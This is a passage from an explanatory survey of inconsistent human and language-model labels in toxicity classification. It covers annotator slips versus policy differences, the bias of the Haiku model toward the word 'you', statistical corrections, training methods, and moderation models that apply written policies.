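| Trained network | Majority vote | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
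| Trained network | Individual labels, slips removed | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |

The trained network's AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The paper's abstract describes a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, but those figures belong to different models. The 0.95 is a published score for trained models on majority labels, and the 0.73 is the oracle's score on individual labels.

The oracle's recall of 0.494 means that about half of the "toxic" labels from individual annotators were given to comments that the majority considers non-toxic. A classifier can match those labels only by disagreeing with the majority.

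Most of the oracle's shortfall comes from stable disagreement. Removing the slips raised its AUC from 0.697 to 0.734, which closes only 12% of the gap to a perfect score. Estimating the slip rate from patterns across annotators instead of repeated labels raised the AUC to 0.806 and closed 36% of the gap. The true share may be higher than 12% because the first method probably leaves some inconsistency in the adjusted scores. On 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled a comment at least three times, it moved the AUC only 35.5% closer to the value calculated from each person's most common answer.

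The oracle has the highest accuracy any classifier could achieve, because no single label for a comment can match more annotators than the majority label. Gordon and colleagues describe its AUC as a maximum too, but a classifier could exceed it. The oracle gives the same score to a comment that 40% of people find toxic and one that nobody does, and a classifier that ranked the first above the second would have a higher AUC.

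The size of the drop also depends on the task. On photographs of everyday objects and animals, the oracle still agreed with 91.1% of individual labels after the adjustment, compared with 62.6% on the credibility of news articles.

### Language models as labellers

With Perspective closing, researchers are turning to language models for toxicity labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared such labels with the crowd's majority votes on 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments, and found that Claude Haiku 5.5 often mistakes the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words.

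This error changes the answer to a common research question, whether discussions become more toxic deeper in a thread. People address each other more often in deeper replies: among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. Haiku therefore flags more harmless comments at greater depths. The share of comments labeled toxic rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 under the crowd's.

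Yue and Vance prove a formula that separates the effects of random and patterned errors. Let $L(Z)$ be the slope of toxicity on reply depth with the crowd's labels and $L(Y)$ the slope with the model's. Let TPR be the model's recall and FPR the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. Then

$$L(Y) - L(Z) = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} - 1)\,L(Z) + S_{\mathrm{FP}} + S_{\mathrm{TP}},$$

where $S_{\mathrm{FP}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{TP}}$ measure how far the false and true positives vary with depth. If errors are unrelated to depth, both terms are zero on average, and the slope only shrinks towards zero. Errors have to vary with depth to create a trend or reverse one. In an example from the paper, toxicity is 10% at every depth, and a labeller catches 80% of toxic comments. It also flags 5% of harmless comments at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level below. It will report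 that toxicity rises by 0.9 points per level, although there is no rise at all.

The placebo test measures the false-positive part directly. It keeps only the comments that the crowd calls non-toxic and calculates the slope of the model's flags on depth. By the crowd's labels there is no toxicity in this group at any depth, so any slope comes from the model's false positives. Because borderline comments may themselves be more common at some depths, Yue and Vance compare the result with that of a single human rater, judged against the other raters' majority:

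| Labeller | False positives, no "you" | False positives, four or more | Placebo slope | Slope on all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% | +1.02 | +0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (5% sample) | 16.5% | 51.5% | +1.37 | +1.24 |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% | +0.01 | −0.08 |

To check that the word itself was responsible, Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" and had Haiku label the comments again. This removed 67% of the distortion in the slope. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the distortion larger. The distortion also varies between models. When the researchers had each model flag as many comments as the crowd did, the open model Gemma 3 showed no clear distortion.

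Some of Haiku's "false positives" look like fair judgements. For example, no rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, but many moderators would. A stricter view of insults aimed at the reader could be a reasonable annotation policy, but it doesn't seem to be the crowd's. Toxicity did not rise with depth when Yue and Vance used looser or stricter cut-offs on the crowd's votes, or when raters had seen the comment being answered. Haiku's labels may still suit a platform with the same policy, but they are a poor replacement for the crowd's labels in a study of trends.

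The usual checks would not catch this. Labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 against the crowd, which most researchers would consider excellent, could still produce any slope from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. A standard correction divides the slope by TPR − FPR, which would undo the shrinkage caused by random errors. Haiku's errors are systematic, so the correction makes its slope less accurate, raising it from 0.93 to 2.02.

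The choice of labels also changes how news sites rank by their share of toxic comments. Under the crowd's labels, 74 pairs of sites have a clear order, and Haiku's labels reverse 16 of them. If a team used Haiku to label both its training and test data, a classifier that learned to flag comments for the word "you" would get a higher test score for doing so.

### Estimating toxicity rates from noisy human labels

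A platform that reports how much of its content is toxic can combine a classifier's labels on everything with human labels on a random sample. As a simplified example, suppose a classifier flags 22% of all comments, but on the sample, the human rate is 14 percentage points lower than the classifier's. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of 8%. Yue and Vance use a version of this method in which humans label the comments that matter most for the trend under study. About 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising slope.

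This correction inherits any errors in the human labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second correction, in which an expert checks a random part of the human sample. If the expert flags 2 percentage points more of the same comments than the annotators did, the estimate in the example becomes 10%. The expert can check doubtful comments more often, as long as every sampled comment has a known chance of selection and the results are weighted accordingly.

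Chew and Williams tested this on simulated data in which 42.6% of items were positive. In their "realistic" scenario, the classifier alone underestimated that rate by 6 percentage points on average. Correcting the estimate with the majority label of two annotators removed nearly all of the average error, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 57% of the time. The particular annotators in each simulated study probably pushed its estimate too high or too low, and these errors cancelled out only across many studies. Adding the expert's labels raised the intervals' coverage to 95%.

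Voting didn't solve the problem because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items. The effect was larger when Chew and Williams used real Wikipedia comments to compare groups of users. According to the consensus of a separate panel of crowdworkers, the odds that a comment contained a personal attack were 0.24 times as high for logged-in editors as for other editors. With two-annotator labels as the reference, this odds ratio averaged about 0.34, so the groups looked more alike than they did under the panel's consensus. The two-stage correction brought the estimate back to about 0.24.

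This method uses the expert's labels as the truth, so its estimate depends on the expert's policy. If the expert exempts politics, the method will accurately estimate that 16.2% of the 10,000 example posts are toxic, but it would estimate 17.6% if the expert followed Perspective's policy.

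## Training methods for random errors and for policy differences

Voting, statistical correction and the removal of suspicious labels can all reduce the harm from random errors. When annotators follow different policies, these methods tend to impose the majority's policy. They also leave unchanged any policy that all annotators share. Other methods keep the policies separate, but someone must then choose which one a platform applies.

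### Repeated labelling

The simplest remedy for carelessness is to give each post to several annotators and take the majority label. If each annotator is wrong with probability $e$, and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3.$$

With an individual error rate of 25%, the majority of three is wrong 15.6% of the time and the majority of five 10.4%.

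Those extra votes might still be more useful on new posts. Suppose a team can collect 30,000 votes. By the $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ rule for random flips, 30,000 posts with one vote each are worth about 7,500 clean labels, 10,000 posts with three votes each about 4,700, and 6,000 posts with five votes each about 3,800. A team with plenty of unlabelled posts should therefore label more posts once each. Repeated labelling makes more sense when relevant posts are scarce, as with a rare slur, and for test sets, where errors distort the score however many posts there are.

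Voting fails on policy differences because the errors are no longer independent. If 30% of annotators exempt politics, a toxic political post gets the exempt label 30% of the time from one annotator, 22% from a majority of three and 16% from a majority of five. If 60% exempt politics, the figures are 60%, 65% and 68%. If everyone does, extra votes change nothing. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) relay an example in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, in which four men find the statement that women should stay in the kitchen inoffensive, while one man and two women find it offensive. The majority label is "not offensive", although both women disagree.

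Some teams keep only the posts that all annotators agree on. Dehghan and colleagues found that this systematically removes the harder examples, and they advise against discarding disputed posts.

### Loss correction

Loss correction changes the training loss and keeps the labels as they are. *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* (Díaz and Steele, 2021) describes the usual steps. The flip rates are first estimated from "anchor points", examples that almost certainly belong to one class. If 40% of blatantly toxic posts have a non-toxic label, then $\eta_1$ is about 40%. During training, the formula for class-dependent noise converts the classifier's probability $p$ into a noisy probability $\tilde p$, and the loss compares $\tilde p$ with the noisy label. After training, the classifier uses $p$ directly.

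With flip rates of 40% for toxic posts and 5% for harmless ones, a post with $p = 0.9$ has $\tilde p = 0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.545$. The classifier can therefore assign the post a 90% probability of being toxic and a 45.5% probability of being labeled non-toxic. A related method weights each label by the ratio of its probability without noise to its probability with noise. For the same post, a toxic label gets a weight of $0.9/0.545 = 1.65$ and a non-toxic label gets $0.1/0.455 = 0.22$.

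Both methods depend on the estimated flip rates. When Díaz and Steele checked their estimates on images with known flip rates, individual estimates were off by up to 9 percentage points.

A topic exemption breaks the assumption that all toxic posts have the same flip rate. Exempting politics in the running example changes 138 of 1,760 toxic labels, an average flip rate of 7.8%. Correcting for that rate means dividing every learned probability by 0.922. The exempt posts' probabilities stay at zero, so the classifier still misses all of them. On every other topic, the correction lowers the effective cut-off from 0.5 to 0.46, and the classifier starts to flag posts that it had correctly left unflagged.

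If somebody could estimate a separate flip rate for each topic, those rates would fix a partial exemption but not a complete one, because a complete exemption leaves no toxic labels on the topic to learn from.

### Removing high-loss examples

A third approach is to delete examples whose labels have low probability under a trained model. Agro and Aldarmaki split their training data into parts. For each part, they trained BERT on the other parts and measured its loss on each example in the part left out. This loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the label in the dataset. They then deleted examples with a loss above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest.

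The method barely worked on labels made by keyword rules. The share of wrong labels fell from 33% to 31% in the Yorùbá data and from 50% to 47% in the Hausa data, and the method deleted many correct labels too. Accuracy dropped from 64.7% to 62.2% on Yorùbá and stayed at about 47% on Hausa. Part of the reason may be the cautious loss thresholds, which were all between 6 and 8. A loss of 6 means the model gave the label a probability of 0.25%, and a model that has learned the keyword rules will rarely give their wrong labels such a low probability.

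Agro and Aldarmaki had more success with CETA, a method that trains two classifiers together and relies on examples where they agree. It added 2 to 3 points on both African-language datasets. But on labels copied from dissenting annotators, it did slightly worse than ordinary training at every noise rate they tried. They suggest having people check labels with high losses instead of deleting them automatically.

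Like a label audit, deleting high-loss labels can mistake a minority's policy for errors and miss a policy that all annotators share. Suppose 40% of the labels on toxic political posts are "non-toxic" because some annotators exempt political speech. A classifier gives these posts a toxicity probability of about 0.6, so the exempt labels have a loss of 0.92 and the others 0.51. A threshold between the two deletes every exempt label, and the next classifier is trained as if all annotators had labeled these posts toxic.

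### Adding a small set of trusted labels

Fine-tuning on trusted labels doesn't require modeling the errors. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021) tested it on Civil Comments in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, treating the human labels as clean. To create a cheaper, less accurate set of labels, they trained nine BERT models on 220,000 comments, stopped early so the models would make mistakes, and averaged their predictions on other comments. The resulting training set had 46,232 comments with human labels and 878,620 with synthetic ones. The synthetic labels were 95% accurate, but about 93% of comments are non-toxic, so labeling every comment non-toxic would be almost as accurate.

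Training on the human labels alone gave an AUC of about 0.943, as did training on all the labels as if they were equally good. A model with one output for each source of labels reached 0.947. Training on all the labels and then fine-tuning on only the human labels, with a much smaller learning rate, worked best. It reached 0.949, which is 0.6 percentage points higher than treating all labels alike. Loss correction made no real difference, since every method scored between 0.9486 and 0.9494 after fine-tuning.

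The gain depended heavily on the accuracy of the synthetic labels. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with synthetic raters trained on 880,000 comments, the labels were 95.5% accurate instead of 95%, and fine-tuning added only 0.1 points.

Fine-tuning did not remove bias against identity groups. Given two harmless comments, only one of which mentioned an identity group, the models scored that one as more toxic between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time. The model trained only on human labels was the least biased on this measure, but by at most half a percentage point.

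In principle, fine-tuning also works for policy differences, because the classifier learns whatever policy the trusted labels follow in the last stage of training. The experiment did not test this, since the synthetic raters had learned from the same crowd's labels. The trusted set would also need enough examples of the disputed topic. At the rates in the running example, 1,000 random posts include only about 14 toxic posts about politics.

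### Separate outputs and separate models

A majority label doesn't record how each annotator voted. If a dataset identifies who gave each label, a model can have a separate output for each person or group. All the labels train the shared lower layers, which learn the language, while each final layer learns only the decisions of one annotator or group. An annotator who exempts political comments from the toxic label then mostly affects the output for that person or group.

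This requires enough labels from each annotator or group, and a small group may have too few even in a large dataset. In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, one label in 20 was clean. The model updated its weights after every 16 comments, so about 44% of updates included no clean label. They found that the shared layers kept shifting to fit the larger source, and the output for clean labels lagged behind. A model would probably have the same difficulty with a community that supplies 5% of the labels.

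Annotators grouped by how they label can differ much more than annotators grouped by gender. Dehghan and colleagues summarise a 2021 study that divided annotators into "optimists" and "pessimists" by how readily they called a text abusive. A classifier trained on the optimists' labels scored 87.5% on the optimists' test labels and 64.5% on the pessimists'. Because the study grouped annotators by strictness, changing the classifier's cut-off might close much of that gap.

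A community can also train its own model. This suits communities that disagree on many topics, but each one needs a full training set, which on Pleroma meant more than 10,000 labels. Borrowing classifiers from other servers, as in ModPair, reduces labelling but can bring in those servers' policies. If two communities disagree only about politics, training separate models also prevents each model from learning from the other community's labels on topics where they agree.

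Separate outputs and models don't correct careless labels, and they can make the problem worse because each has fewer labels to average mistakes out. Someone must still decide who belongs to a community, who may label on its behalf, and whose output determines what happens to a post. If a platform takes a majority vote of the outputs, it applies the majority's policy again.

### Soft labels

A classifier trained on soft labels learns the share of annotators who voted toxic, as in Jigsaw's data, instead of the majority label. This doesn't require knowing who cast each vote. But a share of 0.6 can mean that 40% of annotators exempt the topic, that the post is ambiguous, or that someone clicked the wrong button. Estimating and removing accidental votes first, as Gordon and colleagues do for test labels, would deal with the wrong clicks.

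*Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a second network to weight each annotator's label based on the text, then combines the weighted labels into a soft label. Training alternates between two steps. The first makes a small trial update to the classifier and adjusts the weights so that the updated classifier would do better on a set of posts with trusted labels. The second updates the classifier itself using the new weights. The method groups the trusted posts by topic and true label, and adjusts the weights to improve the classifier on whichever group has the highest loss.

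They tested this on 6,941 questions to chatbots, sorted into 15 categories, and 28,194 chatbot responses, labelled toxic or non-toxic. Three people and three language models had labelled each text, and 1,000 texts in each dataset also had trusted labels. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test texts as a percentage, averaged over the groups and for the worst group:

| Training labels | Questions, average | Questions, worst | Responses, average | Responses, worst |
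|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous texts only | 30.6 | 12.9 | 79.7 | 61.3 |
| Majority vote | 73.8 | 66.6 | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| One model per annotator, then a vote | 70.7 | 56.6 | 81.1 | 57.9 |
| Share of votes | 74.8 | 67.7 | 85.5 | 62.6 |
| 1,000 trusted labels only | 65.3 | 54.1 | 85.0 | 67.1 |
| Weighted votes | 78.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 | 77.8 |

Weighted votes did best in every column. On the responses, though, much of their advantage over majority voting seems to come from the trusted labels, since training on those 1,000 labels alone beat training on the majority vote for all 28,194 responses by almost 6 points. On the questions, which have 15 categories to learn, 1,000 labels were not enough.

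Weighting annotators can also favor one annotation policy over another without anyone noticing. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot explains that the dark web is accessible through the Tor network and warns about the risks. The response could be considered toxic because it tells the user how to get there, or harmless because it gives information with a safety warning. The trusted label is "toxic". If such cases are common, the network learns to give less weight to annotators who label these responses non-toxic. This is appropriate if those annotators were careless, but if they were following a different policy, the method has replaced it with the policy of whoever supplied the 1,000 trusted labels.

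### Models that apply a written policy

If a model takes its policy from a prompt, developers can change the policy by editing the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a developer's policy as input each time they classify a message. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a smaller, four-billion-parameter model that also accepts a free-text policy and can list the categories a message violates. A community using such a model could exempt politics by adding a sentence to the policy, without collecting training labels.

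A model given an unusual policy may still label posts according to what it has learned about offensive language in general. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) trained CoPE, a model with nine billion parameters, to prevent this. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven kinds of content, then made stricter and more lenient versions. For some kinds they also removed individual definitions, which gave about 15 to 25 versions of a policy. They labelled the same posts under each version. A post could violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so the model could get the labels right only by using the policy text.

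Contradictory training works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find vague wording, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each policy. They labelled posts under both versions, reviewed the posts whose labels differed, and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. They acknowledge that highly subjective categories may never reach this level.

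On new posts and new versions of the policies, CoPE had an F1 of 0.90 for toxicity, defined as incivility towards others in the conversation. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.75. For harassment, CoPE scored 0.73 and GPT-4o 0.30. Most of these tests used labels from the same procedure as CoPE's training labels, which favours CoPE. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset from other researchers, both models scored 0.84.

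Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested newer models on the actual policy of Bluesky, a social network. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts themselves according to that policy, which runs to about 3,000 words with the detailed rules they added. The table shows results for the 1,000 posts chosen at random. Every model had the policy in its prompt, except in the row for Llama Guard's own categories:

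| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only 2.7% of these posts broke the rules, so the scores depend on about 27 posts, and small differences mean little. The researchers' labels served as the reference, so Bluesky's low score may also partly reflect a different reading of its policy.

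Llama Guard is a version of Llama 4 that Meta specialised for a fixed list of harms. It did better when given Bluesky's policy, but still did worse than the general model it came from. A model that accepts a policy in its prompt will therefore not necessarily follow it.

Detailed rules mattered more than general principles. Adding detailed rules to short definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. For the best models, past moderation decisions worked about as well as written rules. This could help communities without a written policy, but processing the examples made classification several times slower.

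A written policy still doesn't settle every case. Two models can apply it differently, so choosing a model means choosing one interpretation of it. Gemma 4 sometimes labelled a post "rude" because it fitted the definition, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe because of an exception. When two of the researchers judged which decision was better in cases where the models disagreed, their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27.

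A team that already has good labels can also lose accuracy by using gpt-oss-safeguard instead of a classifier trained on those labels. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. But OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on complex tasks.

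OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) leaves the user to write the policy's categories, definitions and thresholds. Developers can also start from ready-made text, such as the policies for teenagers in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), but then they adopt OpenAI's choices. A model that needs no training labels still needs test labels produced under the same policy.

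### Inferring an annotator's policy

It may be possible to infer an unwritten policy from the labels. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fit a small, readable model to each annotator's labels. They first used a language model to compile 483 safety-relevant concepts, such as ammunition, and marked which ones appear in each text. They then looked for simple rules that predict when the annotator says "unsafe", such as when two particular concepts occur together. Comparing two annotators' rules shows where their policies differ.

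One of their tests resembles a topic exemption. They told GPT-4o to label texts as "Alice", who considers everything about weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers everything about drugs safe. The rules recovered from the labels matched the instructions. The concepts found only in Alice's model were all about drugs, and those found only in Bob's were all about weapons.

The models are less reliable for annotators without such a sharp policy. The abstract gives an accuracy above 80% on labels from language models, but accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% across five language models and two datasets, so the rules don't capture much of what determines the labels.

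Oesterling and colleagues also studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, even if the chatbot's reply was harmless. This problem calls for better annotator training. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions did not clearly cover and should. Most demographic groups also had their own rules for identifying conversations that they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Those differences may reflect values, and neither training nor clearer instructions would remove them.

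An exemption is harder to detect than an extra prohibition with this method, because every rule can only make a text less safe. Alice's tolerance of weapons shows up as missing rules about weapons, but rules could also be missing because an annotator labelled only a few posts on the topic. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' rules to the majority's model so that it covers everyone's concerns. That would always make moderation stricter, so it could never represent a community that wants to allow more.

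### Diagnosing a dataset

A few hundred posts, labelled again, can show which kind of inconsistency a dataset mainly has:

1. Draw a sample with at least 100 posts from each topic that might be disputed, including both toxic and non-toxic labels.
2. Have the original annotators label it again at least a week later, without seeing their first answers. Call the share of labels that change $r$.
3. Have other people label it under the same instructions, ideally members of the community that the classifier will serve. Call the share of their labels that differ from the original ones $b$.
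4. Break both kinds of disagreement down by topic, by direction and by annotator.

If everyone slips at the same rate, two people with the same policy disagree on a share $r$ of posts, just as one person does with their earlier self. Where their policies differ, they disagree unless exactly one of them slips, which has probability $1-r$. If $s$ is the share of posts on which the policies differ, then

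$$b = (1-s)\,r + s\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{b-r}{1-2r}.$$

Suppose a sample of 500 posts gives these results:

| Topic | Posts | Same people disagree ($r$) | Other people disagree ($b$) | Policies differ ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 100 | 14% | 50% | 50% |
| Everything else | 400 | 14% | 17.5% | 5% |
| All | 500 | 14% | 24% | 14% |

The overall figures suggest a moderate difference of policy, and the breakdown shows that nearly all of it concerns politics. The 5% on other topics could be due to chance in a sample of this size. If almost all the political disagreements are over posts that only the newcomers call toxic, the original annotators probably exempt politics.

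Consistent mistakes, such as missing an unfamiliar slur, look like a policy in this test, so it helps to ask annotators to explain some of the disputed labels. Vague instructions can also cause disagreement that looks like a difference in values. Having the same people label posts under more detailed rules can help check for this. Dehghan and colleagues cite a study in which agreement rose from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, when annotators used their own judgement, to 0.78 with detailed rules. If agreement rises that sharply, the instructions probably caused much of the disagreement, but the annotators may not share the values behind the new rules.

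The pattern then suggests a method:

| What the sample shows | Likely cause | What to try | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ is high and $b$ is about the same | Carelessness or ambiguous posts | More labels, early stopping, loss correction | How much accuracy is worth paying for |
| $b$ exceeds $r$, mainly on borderline posts and in one direction | Different strictness | A new cut-off, or soft labels | Where toxicity begins |
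| $b$ exceeds $r$ on one topic | An exemption | Relabelling the topic, separate outputs, or a written policy | Whether to allow the exemption |
| $b$ exceeds $r$ on many topics and in both directions | Different concepts of toxicity | New labels, or one model per community | Which concept the platform needs |
| Agreement rises sharply with detailed rules | Vague instructions | Rewriting the rules and relabelling disputed posts | What the rules should say |

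Many datasets will show more than one pattern. In that case, a team should first group annotators by the policy they follow, then take majority votes only within each group. Taking a vote across all annotators first may erase the minority's policy before anyone notices it.
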